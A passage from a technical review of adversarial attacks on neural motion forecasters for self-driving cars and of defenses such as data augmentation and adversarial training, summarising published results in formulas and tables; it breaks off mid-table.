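# Adversarial training and certified defenses for neural motion forecasters

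## How motion forecasters work and how their input is attacked

A motion forecaster is a neural network that predicts where nearby vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians will be over the next few seconds from their positions over the last few. A self-driving car uses these predictions to decide whether to brake, yield or carry on. In the early 2020s, researchers began to show that small, well-chosen changes to one vehicle's observed path can throw the forecast off by meters. Others have since looked for defenses, including adversarial training and certification. In adversarial training, developers train the network on altered paths, which they compute during training to make its current forecasts worse. In certification, they compute a limit on how far any allowed change could move the forecast.

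### The forecasting task

Most self-driving software runs as a chain. Perception turns camera and lidar readings into tracks of surrounding objects, the forecaster extends each track into the future, a planner chooses the car's path around the predicted ones, and a controller steers and brakes to follow it. Benchmarks usually test the forecaster alone. Wang, Lavoie and colleagues (2025) point out in *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* that these benchmarks use noise-free tracks and leave out what the planner does with the forecasts, so a better score does not necessarily mean better driving.

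The forecaster's main input is the history, which is each road user's past positions recorded at a fixed interval. Many forecasters also take speed, heading or a map of the lanes. The history is short. *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) uses a setup for nuScenes, a dataset of urban driving, in which the forecaster gets four positions half a second apart and predicts the next twelve, covering six seconds. With so few positions, each coordinate can strongly affect the forecast. For example, if a car's path is simply extrapolated from its last two positions, moving the last one half a meter sideways changes the computed velocity by 1 m/s and puts the predicted position 6.5 meters off after six seconds.

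The same past motion can lead to different futures. For example, a car approaching a junction at a steady speed may go straight or turn. A network trained to output one path with the lowest average error tends to place it somewhere between the two, where no car would drive. Most forecasters therefore output several paths with probabilities, or a distribution to sample paths from.

A common way to generate different possible paths from the same history is to feed the network an extra random input, called the latent variable. In a conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE), a second network takes the true future as input during training and encodes it as a distribution over the latent variable. The forecaster learns to reconstruct the future from the history and a draw from that distribution, while a penalty keeps the distribution close to one computed from the history alone. At prediction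 time the true future is unavailable, so the draws come from the history-only distribution. In a conditional generative adversarial network (conditional GAN), the second network instead learns to distinguish generated futures from recorded ones, and its output provides the forecaster's training signal. Trajectron++, a 2020 forecaster used in most of the attack studies, is a CVAE. The randomness matters for attack and defense because the same history gives different forecasts on different runs, so the gradient may change direction from one draw to the next.

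### Scoring a forecast

The two standard scores are distances in meters. If a forecast has $L$ steps, with predicted positions $p_t$ and true positions $s_t$, then average displacement error and final displacement error are

$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} \lVert p_t - s_t \rVert, \qquad \text{FDE} = \lVert p_L - s_L \rVert .$$

Suppose a car drives straight along the x-axis and its next three positions are (5, 0), (10, 0) and (15, 0). The forecaster predicts (5, 0.5), (9.4, 0.8) and (13.2, 2.4), a path that slows down and drifts left. The distances between the predicted and actual positions are 0.5, 1.0 and 3.0 m, so the average displacement error (ADE) is 4.5/3 = 1.5 m and the final displacement error (FDE) is 3.0 m.

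For forecasters with several outputs, reviews such as *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) give best-of-K versions of the error metrics, which keep only the prediction closest to the truth. If the forecaster in the example also predicts a second path, with distances of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 m, the best-of-2 ADE becomes 0.4 m, even if the forecaster gave that path a probability of one percent. Raising K makes a lucky hit more likely, and *Recent Advances in Multi-Agent Human Trajectory Prediction* (2025) warns that this makes the scores deceptively low. Because the score counts only the best path, a large best-of-K error under attack means that all K paths went wrong.

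Clean error is the error on unmodified histories. Robust error is the error on histories changed by a stated attack, and it can be interpreted only if the attack and its strength are known. Errors in meters are comparable only between studies that use the same score. Zhang and colleagues took the single most probable path from Trajectron++, while other studies average over a hundred sampled paths or take the best of six.

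### A driver as the attacker

The attacker in this literature usually drives another car. In Zhang and colleagues' scenario, the attacker drives near the self-driving car and departs from a normal path by at most a meter. The self-driving car's perception system records this path correctly, but its forecaster predicts a maneuver the attacker doesn't intend to make, such as a lane change, and its planner brakes unnecessarily.

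In one of their cases, the two cars drove side by side, and the attacker could shift positions by up to half a meter over three seconds. The forecast's average error to the left rose from 0.18 to 1.27 m. With the planning logic of Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving system, the self-driving car would then have braked at 12 m/s², more than the software allows in normal driving. In another case, the altered path hid a real lane change, and the warning came 2.5 seconds late. The team also reproduced a fake lane change against Apollo 6.0 in a simulator.

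The attacker must compute the path before driving it, and so has to predict where everyone else will be. Even so, over 75 scenarios, attacks that used these predictions caused 95% as much error as attacks with perfect knowledge of the surroundings, because the forecast for a vehicle depends mostly on that vehicle's own track.

Sensor error also changes the history. If a lidar misplaces a car by 20 cm, or a tracker loses it for half a second, the forecaster receives a history that the car never drove. Unlike an attack, this error isn't chosen to do damage, so it hits the forecaster's weak spots only by chance. Hagenus, Mathiesen and colleagues (2024), in *A survey on robustness in trajectory prediction for autonomous vehicles*, tie adversarial robustness to small worst-case changes, whereas developers can imitate sensor noise by adding random noise to the data.

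The correct forecast also differs between the two cases. A sensor error doesn't change where the car actually goes, but a driver who really takes the altered path may end up somewhere other than where the recording shows. Most studies still score the forecast against the recording. Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025) object that the recorded future may not be reachable from the altered path, in which case the measured error is weak evidence about the forecaster.

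### Computing the altered path

Write $H$ for the history, $F$ for the true future, $f$ for the forecaster and $E$ for an error such as ADE. The perturbation set $C$ contains every change $\delta$ that the defender assumes an attacker can make. The attacker looks for

$$\max_{\delta \in C} \; E\big(f(H+\delta),\, F\big).$$

For a neural network no formula gives this maximum, so the attacker searches. The standard search is projected gradient descent, or PGD (in this use it climbs, since the goal is a larger error):

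1. Start from no change, or from a small random one.
2. Run the forecaster on $H+\delta$, compute the error, and take its gradient with respect to every coordinate of $\delta$.
3. Move $\delta$ a small step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the error: $\delta' = \delta + \alpha \nabla_\delta E$.
4. Project: replace $\delta'$ with the nearest change inside $C$. If the only limit is 1 m per coordinate, a value of 1.3 m becomes 1 m.
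5. Repeat from step 2, often a hundred times, and keep the most harmful change found.

Zhang and colleagues altered the fourth step. They multiplied the whole change by the largest factor between 0 and 1 that satisfied their limits on position, speed and acceleration, which shrinks the change but keeps its shape.

PGD can stop at an input change that is worse only than similar changes, so the robust error it finds is a lower bound on the true worst-case error. A low value can mean that the forecaster is robust or that the search was poor. This ambiguity affects every defense that researchers have tested only with attacks.

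A moving car also makes a new forecast several times a second, and an attacker who wants to cause a crash may have to mislead many forecasts in a row with a single altered path, which is harder. On Apolloscape, another urban dataset, Zhang and colleagues raised ADE by 239% and FDE by 206% when they attacked one forecast, but by 142% and 127% when one altered path had to work across three seconds of forecasts.

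### What the attacker knows and wants

The procedure above is a white-box attack because the attacker has the network's parameters and can compute gradients. A black-box attacker can only run the forecaster and see its output. Zhang and colleagues built a black-box attack from particle swarm optimization, which moves ten candidate changes around while pulling them toward the best one found so far. It was about as effective as PGD, probably because the attacker changes only a few two-dimensional positions within tight limits, which leaves little space to search.

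*DTP-Attack* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) needs even less information, only whether the forecast's error has passed a threshold. The method starts from an altered path that already succeeds and shrinks the change. It alternates sideways steps, which keep the distance to the original path about the same, with steps toward the original, and rejects any step that makes the attack fail. With changes below 0.45 m, the attack made the forecast show a wrong maneuver in 41 to 81% of attempts, and when aimed at accuracy it multiplied the error by 1.9 to 4.2. However, checking the threshold requires both the forecast and the true future, and an outsider on the road has access to neither.

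An attacker with no access to the target forecaster can compute the change against a different forecaster and hope that it also works on the target. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, about 90% of changes made this way raised the target's error at least somewhat.

An adaptive attacker knows both the defense and the forecaster and designs the attack around them. For example, if the defense smooths each history before passing it to the forecaster, the attacker computes the gradient through the smoothing as well. Zhang and colleagues tested their own defenses this way. Tests in which the attacker knows nothing about the defense are much weaker evidence that it works.

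Attackers also differ in what they want. With a random, or undirected, goal any error will do, and the attacker simply maximizes ADE or FDE in whatever direction the forecast gives way. With a directional goal only error to the left, right, front or rear counts. The attacker projects each step's error onto the chosen direction and averages:

$$D = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} (p_t - s_t)^{\top} r_t ,$$

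where $r_t$ is a vector of length one that points, say, to the left of the car's true direction of travel. In the three-step example the leftward error is (0.5 + 0.8 + 2.4)/3 = 1.23 m and the rearward error is (0 + 0.6 + 1.8)/3 = 0.8 m. Leftward error imitates a lane change and rearward error imitates braking. Zhang and colleagues treat an average deviation of 1.85 m, half the width of a lane, as the point where the planner's decision is likely to change.

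Some attacks aim to cause a collision rather than a large forecast error. Schumann and colleagues searched for altered left turns that would end in a collision while the forecast still looked like the harmless original. Using drives recorded in a simulator, they put at least 70% of the altered paths on a collision course that the forecaster did not predict, 1.2 seconds before the possible impact. In the variants with realistic steering and acceleration, ADE was about the same as on unmodified histories, so a defense judged on ADE alone could miss this attack.

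### How much damage the attacks do

The 2022 study by Zhang and colleagues is the usual starting point. They attacked three forecasters: FQA and GRIP++, which output one path each, and Trajectron++. They used 100 randomly chosen scenarios each from Apolloscape, nuScenes and the highway dataset NGSIM. They report that the white-box attack raised ADE by 167% and FDE by 150% on average. The deviation exceeded half a lane in 62.2% of the attacks. On Apolloscape, ADE still rose by 86% when they limited shifts to 0.2 m.

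Trajectron++ was the most accurate forecaster on unmodified histories in all three datasets, but under attack FQA was more accurate on Apolloscape and NGSIM. FQA relies mainly on the last two positions in the history, so changes to earlier ones have little effect. Using the map cut Trajectron++'s ADE by 22% on unmodified histories and 31% on attacked ones, presumably because the attacker cannot change the map.

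Later work suggests that the 2022 percentages overstate the error a real driver could cause. Schumann and colleagues ran the same kind of attack on Trajectron++ in their left-turn scenario, and ADE rose from 0.115 to 3.073 m, but the altered paths required accelerations that no car can produce. When they allowed only drivable changes, ADE was 1.030 m. When they also kept the attacker close to the original route after the moment of prediction, it was 0.250 m, still about twice the clean error. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older attack, which takes its acceleration limits from the data, because their data included collisions that loosened those limits.

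Two further studies from the same group at Delft examined whether newer forecasters hold up better. *STEP* (Schumann, Mészáros and colleagues, 2025) attacked Wayformer, AutoBot and ADAPT, which date from 2022 and 2023, on rounD, a set of recordings from German roundabouts. *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026) measured undefended ADAPT and Trajectron++ as a baseline, on rounD and on L-GAP, the left-turn data from the driving simulator. All the attacks were white-box and limited to drivable changes.

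| Forecaster | Data | Clean ADE (m) | Attacked, 0.25 m limit | Attacked, 1 m limit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | rounD | 1.359 | 10.178 | 10.228 | Schumann and colleagues, *STEP* |
| AutoBot | rounD | 1.646 | 14.477 | 14.494 | Schumann and colleagues, *STEP* |
| ADAPT | rounD | 1.735 | 1.821 | 2.319 | Schumann and colleagues, *STEP* |
| Trajectron++ | rounD | 0.116 | 4.989 | 6.335 | Schumann and colleagues, 2026 |
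| ADAPT | rounD | 0.537 | 0.655 | 0.747 | Schumann and colleagues, 2026 |
| Trajectron++ | L-GAP | 0.473 | 0.663 | 2.057 | Schumann and colleagues, 2026 |
| ADAPT | L-GAP | 1.169 | 1.867 | 2.952 | Schumann and colleagues, 2026 |

The *STEP* rows give best-of-6 error, which is the error of the closest of six predicted paths, so the useful comparison is within each row. Wayformer's error grows about sevenfold and AutoBot's almost ninefold, and all six predicted paths are far from the true one.

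A stronger attack should do more damage, but in those two rows, quadrupling the allowance makes almost no difference. Changes computed against one forecaster also hurt a second about as much as changes computed against the second directly. The error of FJMP, a fourth forecaster whose gradients the team could not compute, rose from 2.0 to about 12.6 m under changes meant for the others. Schumann and colleagues take this as a sign that attacks transfer easily. But their procedure also smooths the altered path, and the published comparison has no row for histories that were only smoothed, so smoothing may explain some of the rise. The comparison shows that these forecasters fail badly on mildly altered histories, but not how much of the failure is due to the attack.

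In the L-GAP rows, error rises as the limit widens, which is closer to what one would expect. These rows also give reason to doubt that ADAPT is robust by design. Its error rises by about a third on the roundabouts in *STEP*, but reaches two and a half times the clean value on the left turns.

All the forecasters in the table date from 2023 or earlier. The 2026 study lists diffusion models and large language models among current forecasting designs but tests neither. In a paper from the same month, Li and colleagues were still attacking Trajectron++ and GRIP++.

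## Deciding which perturbations to defend against

Robust error depends on the perturbation set as well as on the forecaster. Two 2022 papers by overlapping teams attacked AgentFormer, a CVAE forecaster from 2021, on nuScenes, and both limited position shifts to 1 m. *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks* (Cao, Xu and colleagues) allowed any shift within the limit, and AgentFormer's ADE rose from 1.86 to 8.57 m. *AdvDO* (Cao, Xiao and colleagues) allowed only paths that a car could drive, and ADE rose from 1.83 to 3.39 m. Comparing two defenses by their robust errors therefore makes sense only if both were tested against the same perturbation set.

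### Limits on distance

The simplest sets limit only how far the positions move. A history of $n$ positions has $2n$ coordinates, so a change $\delta$ is a list of $2n$ numbers. The two usual limits are

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon, \qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2} \le \varepsilon .$$

Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 1 m and the history has four positions. Under the L-infinity bound, the attacker can move all four positions 1 m forward and 1 m sideways, which is 1.41 m diagonally. Under the L2 bound, the attacker can move one position by 1 m or all four by 0.5 m each. If the history has twelve positions, the attacker can move all of them by only 0.29 m each. Certificates usually give L2 limits, so how far they allow every position to move at once depends on the length of the history.

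The 1 m figure comes from lane and car widths. Zhang and colleagues note that lanes in their datasets are about 3.7 m wide and cars about 1.7 m, which leaves a centered car 1 m on each side. Schumann and colleagues, in their 2025 attack, assume a 3.5 m lane and get 0.9 m. This reasoning supports a limit only on sideways shifts, not on shifts along the road.

The size of the perturbation limit matters a lot even when the car stays in its lane. On Apolloscape, Zhang and colleagues found that 53.6% of the forecast deviations exceeded half a lane width with a 1 m limit, and 27% with a 0.2 m limit. Error can also grow unevenly as the limit rises. When Schumann and colleagues attacked undefended Trajectron++ on left turns in 2026, ADE was 0.844 m at a limit of 0.5 m and 2.057 m at 1 m, so testing only up to 0.5 m would have missed most of the damage.

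Limiting only how far an attacker can move each position allows many motions that no car can produce. If the attacker moves the last position 1 m forward and the one before it 1 m back, the speed computed between them rises by 4 m/s when positions are recorded every 0.5 s and by 20 m/s when they are recorded every 0.1 s.

### Adding limits on speed and acceleration

Zhang and colleagues kept the 1 m limit on each position and added limits on five quantities: speed, acceleration along and across the direction of travel, and the rate of change of each acceleration. They computed each quantity's mean and standard deviation over the dataset and rejected any altered path with a value more than three standard deviations from the mean. They also included three recorded positions on either side of the altered stretch in the check, so that the path could not jump where the alteration began or ended.

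The same rule gives very different perturbation sets on different datasets because its limits come from the data. The limit on acceleration along the road is 9.9 m/s² on Apolloscape, 2.55 m/s² on nuScenes and 1.5 m/s² on NGSIM. An attacker on Apolloscape can brake almost seven times as hard as one on NGSIM, so the robust errors on these two datasets aren't measured against equally strong attackers.

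When a proposed change $\Delta$ breaks a limit, the attack scales it down by the factor

$$\theta = \max\{\,c \in [0,1] : H + c\,\Delta \ \text{satisfies every limit}\,\}.$$

The effect depends heavily on how often the dataset records positions. Let $x_t$ be the distance along the road at step $t$ and $\Delta t$ the time between steps. The acceleration computed from three neighboring positions is

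$$a_t = \frac{x_{t+1} - 2x_t + x_{t-1}}{\Delta t^2}.$$

Moving only $x_t$ by 1 m changes $a_t$ by $2/\Delta t^2$, which is 2/0.25 = 8 m/s² at 2 samples a second and 2/0.01 = 200 m/s² at 10 samples a second. Suppose acceleration may change by at most 3 m/s². Then $\theta$ is 3/8 = 0.375 at the lower rate and 3/200 = 0.015 at the higher one. The attacker can move that point by 37.5 cm in the first case and 1.5 cm in the second, even though the nominal limit is 1 m in both.

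The actual limits apply to the resulting acceleration, so a car that is already braking hard has less room to brake harder. The limit on the acceleration's rate of change is often stricter. For a car at constant speed on nuScenes, moving one point by 1 m changes the computed rate of change by 24 m/s³, and the limit is 3.9 m/s³, so $\theta$ is about 0.16.

Smooth changes can be much larger. An extra 2 m/s² of acceleration, held for 1.1 seconds, moves a car more than a meter without any sudden jump. But $\theta$ scales the smooth and jagged parts of a change together, so one out-of-line point can shrink an otherwise drivable change to almost nothing.

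The rule can also allow paths that no car can drive. Schumann and colleagues found that this attack's paths on the left-turn data needed an average acceleration of 49 m/s² and turns with a radius of about 5 cm. That data was recorded at 10 samples a second, and collisions had loosened the limits. They also point out that the rule limits only the final values, not how far each value may depart from what the driver did.

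Cao, Xiao and colleagues object to taking limits from data because the largest acceleration in nuScenes is over 20 m/s², about twice what a top sports car can manage. This objection doesn't quite fit the published rule, whose limit for nuScenes is 2.55 m/s². Their stronger objection is that the rule limits the wrong quantities. A car's steering limits the curvature of its path, which is one divided by the turning radius. The rule instead limits sideways acceleration, which is speed squared times curvature. At 1 m/s, the nuScenes limit of 0.94 m/s² therefore permits a turn with a radius of about 1 m, while real cars need several meters.

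### Generating changes through a vehicle model

The *AdvDO* attack changes what the driver does with the pedals and steering wheel, and then computes the resulting positions. It uses a kinematic bicycle model, a standard simplification that treats a car as having one front and one rear wheel. The state consists of position $(x, y)$, heading $\varphi$ and speed $v$, and the controls are acceleration $a$ and curvature $\kappa$. At each step,

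$$\begin{aligned} v_{t+1} &= v_t + a_t\,\Delta t, & \varphi_{t+1} &= \varphi_t + v_t\,\kappa_t\,\Delta t,\\ x_{t+1} &= x_t + v_t\cos\varphi_t\,\Delta t, & y_{t+1} &= y_t + v_t\sin\varphi_t\,\Delta t . \end{aligned}$$

These formulas are differentiable, so the attacker can compute how a small change in steering or acceleration at any moment would affect the forecast error. The attack first joins the recorded positions, which are half a second apart on nuScenes, with straight lines. It then adjusts the controls until the simulated path passes close to the recorded positions and respects the limits of a real vehicle. Finally, it runs PGD on every $a_t$ and $\kappa_t$ instead of on the positions, simulating the new path and clipping the controls to the vehicle's limits in each round. Cao and colleagues used 30 rounds.

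The attack also penalizes moving more than about 1 m from the original path and getting too close to other road users. The penalty discourages larger shifts without ruling them out, so the 1 m limit is softer than the L-infinity bound.

The model rules out sideways jumps, since the car moves only in the direction it faces, and turning on the spot, since heading changes in proportion to speed. Limits on $a$ and $\kappa$ exclude impossible braking and turns that are too tight. In the *AdvDO* tests, 9 to 19% of the paths from Zhang and colleagues' search broke the curvature limit, while none from the vehicle model did. Five licensed drivers looked at 50 of the generated paths and judged that, on average, about two of them broke traffic rules.

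The results for AgentFormer show how much the choice of set and search matters:

| Attack on AgentFormer, nuScenes | Clean ADE (m) | Attacked ADE (m) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any shift of up to 1 m per coordinate | 1.86 | 8.57 | Cao and colleagues, *Robust Trajectory Prediction* |
| Search with limits from the data | 1.83 | 2.34 | Cao and colleagues, *AdvDO* |
| Same search with real vehicle limits | 1.83 | 1.88 | Cao and colleagues, *AdvDO* |
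| Vehicle model, final state unchanged | 1.83 | 2.23 | Cao and colleagues, *AdvDO* |
| Vehicle model, first state unchanged | 1.83 | 3.39 | Cao and colleagues, *AdvDO* |

With real vehicle limits, the search barely raised AgentFormer's error. An attack using the vehicle model nearly doubled that error with drivable paths, so the search result alone does not show that AgentFormer is robust to drivable attacks. The search probably failed because it shrinks the whole perturbation, which makes effective drivable paths hard to reach. The 8.57 m and 3.39 m figures are harder to compare because the two studies also used different numbers of attack steps.

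Li and colleagues respond to the same difficulty by dropping the physical limits. They argue that hand-set limits are too rigid and leave attacks stuck at poor solutions, and that an altered path will be realistic if it stays close to the original. The *AdvDO* results support the point about poor solutions, but staying close does little to guarantee realism. Li and colleagues report changes below 0.45 m. Moving one position sideways by 0.45 m changes the computed sideways acceleration by 3.6 m/s² at 2 samples a second, almost four times Zhang and colleagues' nuScenes limit, and by 90 m/s² at 10 samples a second.

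### Keeping the original maneuver possible

A perturbed history can be drivable and still make the recorded future impossible. If the altered approach leaves a car unable to make its recorded left turn, a forecast that it will go straight is right but has a large average displacement error (ADE), because ADE is measured against the recorded turn.

Schumann and colleagues designed their 2025 attack to avoid this. They also use a vehicle model, but alter the controls both before and after the moment of prediction. The forecaster receives only the altered history. They use the altered future to check that the car could still complete roughly the same maneuver.

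At each step, the attacker may change acceleration by up to 2 m/s² and curvature by up to 0.05 per meter. The resulting acceleration must stay within the range found in the dataset, and the resulting curvature must stay within 0.2 per meter, which corresponds to a turning radius of 5 m. These limits suit slow turns better than fast driving. At 15 m/s, an extra curvature of 0.05 per meter adds 11 m/s² of sideways acceleration, which is more than ordinary tires can hold.

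A separate penalty keeps the path close to the original. For a position at distance $d$ from its original location, the penalty is $-\ln(0.9 - d)$, with distances in meters. The penalty is about 0.1 at the original location and 2.3 at 0.8 m, and it grows without limit as $d$ approaches 0.9 m. If a step would cross the 0.9 m boundary, the attack halves the step until the position stays inside.

For the history, $d$ can be the distance to the recorded position at the same moment, while for the future it is the distance to the nearest point on the recorded route. The car's future trajectory may therefore run ahead of or behind the recorded timing, as long as it stays near the route. ADE still compares positions at the same moments, so some of the measured error may reflect a real change in timing.

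Constraining the future made the attacks much smaller. When the attack maximized ADE, the largest shift in the history fell from 0.84 to 0.15 m on average, far below the nominal 0.9 m, and the resulting ADE was 0.250 m. An attack that maximized final displacement error under the same limits raised ADE to 0.581 m, about five times the clean value, so the first attack did not find the worst case. The penalty may have weakened the first attack because it pulls the path toward the original even when the path is well inside the boundary.

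### Loose or narrow

A forecaster that is robust to every change in a broad set is also robust to every change in any subset. For example, a guarantee for all shifts of up to 1 m per coordinate covers every drivable path within that limit. Defending against a broad set is useful when nobody knows exactly what an attacker will do.

But a loose set also uses network capacity on motion that no driver could produce, and it can require the same forecast for cars that are moving differently. Suppose two cars are recorded at constant speeds of 10 m/s and 11.3 m/s. Over the 1.5 seconds of a nuScenes history, the faster car can start 1 m behind the slower one and finish 1 m ahead, so the two histories are never more than 1 m apart. Six seconds later, the cars are 9 m apart. If the forecaster gives both the same forecast, it must be at least 4.5 m off for one of them. Both histories are drivable, so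 a vehicle model alone doesn't solve this problem.

There is some evidence that narrower sets also work better for adversarial training. In *AdvDO*, a copy of AgentFormer trained on paths from the vehicle model had an ADE of 2.54 m under the vehicle-model attack, against 2.81 m for a copy trained on paths from Zhang and colleagues' search. The first copy also had a lower ADE under the search attack, at 2.42 m against 2.72 m. Cao and colleagues suggest that the second copy did worse because its training paths were unrealistic. However, the search was also the weaker attack, so the difference could be due to attack strength rather than realism.

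A narrow perturbation set can leave out attacks that a driver could carry out. If the original driver kept a steady speed, an attacker who instead brakes at 6 m/s² during the last half second of the history ends up 0.75 m behind the recorded position. That is feasible and within the 0.9 m limit, but the 2025 attack excludes it because acceleration may change by only 2 m/s². Requiring the original maneuver to remain possible also leaves out attackers who are willing to abandon it.

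Sensor errors are a separate problem because they don't have to produce a path that a car could drive. At 10 samples a second, a 20 cm error in one position appears as an acceleration of 40 m/s², so a set of drivable paths excludes it. To defend against both hostile drivers and sensor errors, a defender could use a vehicle model for the drivers and a small L-infinity bound, perhaps 0.2 m, for the errors. Neither set covers a tracker that loses a car for half a second, since that removes positions from the history instead of moving them.

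## Adding perturbed and simulated trajectories to the training data

Data augmentation means training a forecaster on altered copies of recorded drives as well as on the drives themselves. It takes the least computation of any way to change the training, because developers can make the copies without attacking the forecaster. Adversarial training needs a new search for attacks on the current forecaster at every update. Zhang and colleagues chose augmentation partly to avoid these repeated searches. They also doubted that training against one attack goal would protect against the others.

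### Why random changes miss the worst ones

Augmentation lowers the average error over changes drawn from some distribution $Q$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim Q}\,E\big(f(H+\delta),F\big).$$

An attacker instead looks for the worst change, and a rough calculation shows how much more harmful it can be than a random one. A small change raises the error by about $\sum_i g_i\delta_i$, where $\delta_i$ is the change in coordinate $i$ and $g_i$ is the gradient of the error with respect to that coordinate. If every $|g_i|$ equals $g$ and each of the $2n$ coordinates can move by at most $\varepsilon$, the worst change moves every coordinate by $\varepsilon$ in its harmful direction and raises the error by $2n\varepsilon g$. If each coordinate moves independently by a uniformly random amount between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, most of the effects cancel. The total then has mean zero and standard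 deviation $\varepsilon g\sqrt{2n/3}$, and half of the random changes lower the error. For a history of four positions, the standard deviation is $1.6\,\varepsilon g$, about a fifth of the worst-case increase of $8\,\varepsilon g$. For 20 positions, it is about an eleventh of the worst-case increase.

Random changes can still help, because training on them makes the forecaster less sensitive to its input. Suppose the forecast responds linearly to small changes, so that $f(H+\delta)=f(H)+J\delta$ for some matrix $J$, and the coordinates of $\delta$ are independent with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. Then

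$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(H+\delta)-F\rVert^2=\lVert f(H)-F\rVert^2+\sigma^2\sum_{i,j}J_{ij}^2 .$$

The last term pushes every entry of $J$ toward zero. This makes the forecaster less sensitive to an attacker's perturbations, but also to real changes in speed and direction, so clean error may rise.

The training target can also be a problem, because the recorded future may not fit a driver who takes the altered path. Hagenus and colleagues also describe rotating or mirroring whole trajectories. The target stays correct because the history and the future change together, but the path keeps its shape, so this adds no new kinds of motion to the training data.

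### Random changes within physical limits

Zhang and colleagues noticed that attack paths keep changing acceleration, which recorded paths rarely do. Their augmentation adds such paths to the training data:

1. During training, pick half of the trajectories at random.
2. Add a random change to the positions.
3. Shrink the change by the factor $\theta$ until the path satisfies the attack's own limits.
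4. Train on the result, allowing twice the usual number of iterations.

They tested this on Apolloscape against attackers who knew the defense. For Trajectron++, error under attack fell by 24%, but the benefit varied between forecasters. They think that Trajectron++, a complicated network with a simple input, had overfitted and that the augmentation partly corrected this. When they also smoothed the histories during training and testing, error under attack fell by 26% on average, while error on normal histories rose by 11%. The combination failed in the case where an altered path hid a real lane change, because that path was smooth and neither smoothing nor training on jerky paths helped much.

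Apolloscape also suits this recipe unusually well because its limits are loose and its sampling rate is low. If a car drives at constant speed and one position moves 1 m along the road, $\theta$ shrinks the shift to 70 cm on Apolloscape but to 0.5 cm on NGSIM. Random changes are nearly always jagged, so on NGSIM the forecaster would train on almost unaltered histories.

In *Robust Trajectory Prediction*, Cao and colleagues retested the defense on nuScenes with a stronger attack that allowed any shift within the L-infinity bound. With a 1 m limit, augmentation cut AgentFormer's ADE under attack from 8.57 to 7.22 m and raised its clean ADE from 1.86 to 2.08 m. They also tested Social-GAN, a conditional GAN, and a smaller AgentFormer. Across the three forecasters and limits of 0.5 and 1 m, error under attack fell by 14 to 19% and clean error rose by 12 to 13%. However, they describe the method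 as augmentation "with adversarial examples", whereas Zhang and colleagues used random changes, so the two methods may differ.

### Steering recorded cars onto new paths

Cao and colleagues' own augmentation moves each car in a consistent direction instead of jittering its positions. They use a version of the kinematic bicycle model whose state at each step is $s_t=(p_t,\kappa_t,a_t)$: position, curvature and acceleration. The controls are the acceleration $a_t$ and the rate of change of curvature $\dot\kappa_t$. Since the model controls only how fast curvature changes, the path cannot switch abruptly from straight to sharply curved. The procedure is:

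1. Write each recorded path as a sequence of these states.
2. For each vehicle, pick forward, backward, left or right at random.
3. Adjust the controls to move the path in that direction while keeping it away from other vehicles.
4. Clip the shift so that the vehicle stays in its lane.

For the third step, let $X$ be the recorded path, $X'$ the new one, $d$ a vector of length one in the chosen direction, and $X_i$ the paths of the other $m-1$ vehicles. The controls minimize

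$$(X-X')\cdot d \;+\; \gamma\,\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{i}\frac{1}{\lVert X'-X_i\rVert+1}.$$

The first term falls as the path moves in direction $d$. The second is a collision penalty with weight $\gamma$. A vehicle at distance zero adds 1 to the sum, one at 1 m adds 0.5, and one at 9 m adds 0.1. The forecaster doesn't appear in the formula, so these paths are new driving data rather than attacks on the forecaster.

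Cao and colleagues added generated paths to counter overfitting in adversarial training, following work on image classifiers suggesting that extra data should be realistic and diverse. In their full method, RobustTraj, the training attacks start from both recorded and generated paths. The ablation below, on the smaller AgentFormer, isolates the effect of the generated paths. The distances in the headings are the attack limits.

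| Training | Clean ADE, 0.5 m (m) | Robust ADE, 0.5 m (m) | Clean ADE, 1 m (m) | Robust ADE, 1 m (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded drives, no defense | 2.05 | 6.86 | 2.05 | 11.53 |
| Full adversarial training, without generated paths | 2.23 | 3.71 | 2.19 | 3.83 |
| Full adversarial training, with generated paths | 2.14 | 3.69 | 2.11 | 3.82 |

Adding generated paths recovered at least half of the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training. Robust error fell by only 0.01 to 0.02 m, which could easily be chance, since the table gives a single figure per setting. The gain in clean accuracy is also small, but it appears at both limits. The ablation doesn't include a model trained on generated paths without adversarial training, so it's unclear whether the paths would offer any protection by themselves.

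### Adding noise to a learned code

Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Semi-supervised Semantics-guided Adversarial Training for Robust Trajectory Prediction*, compared two kinds of augmentation as baselines for their own defense. One, which they call heuristic, adds random changes of up to 1 m to the history. The other, which they call data-driven, makes its changes inside the network:

1. An encoder compresses the recorded history into a short list of numbers, the latent code.
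2. An additional decoder turns latent codes back into histories.
3. Gaussian noise added to the code of a real history gives a slightly different code.
4. The decoder turns this code into a new history for training.

Ideally, nearby codes represent similar, plausible motion, so the new histories vary as real driving does. But a small change in the code can move a path far on the road, and the method does not limit that distance in meters.

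All versions used the feature extractor of LaneGCN, a forecaster from 2020. The attacks could move positions by up to 1 m and were designed to increase average displacement error (ADE), rightward error or forward error. The last two columns give error only in the attacked direction.

| Dataset | Augmentation | Clean ADE (m) | ADE attack (m) | Sideways attack (m) | Forward attack (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
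| Argoverse 1 | None | 1.43 | 5.17 | 1.66 | 3.78 |
| Argoverse 1 | Heuristic | 1.54 | 4.62 | 1.09 | 3.24 |
| Argoverse 1 | Data-driven | 2.50 | 4.53 | 0.74 | 2.73 |
| Argoverse 2 | None | 0.79 | 4.52 | 1.27 | 3.17 |
| Argoverse 2 | Heuristic | 0.97 | 3.52 | 1.21 | 4.24 |
| Argoverse 2 | Data-driven | 1.99 | 4.43 | 0.78 | 2.61 |
| Apolloscape | None | 1.78 | 3.93 | 1.54 | 3.42 |
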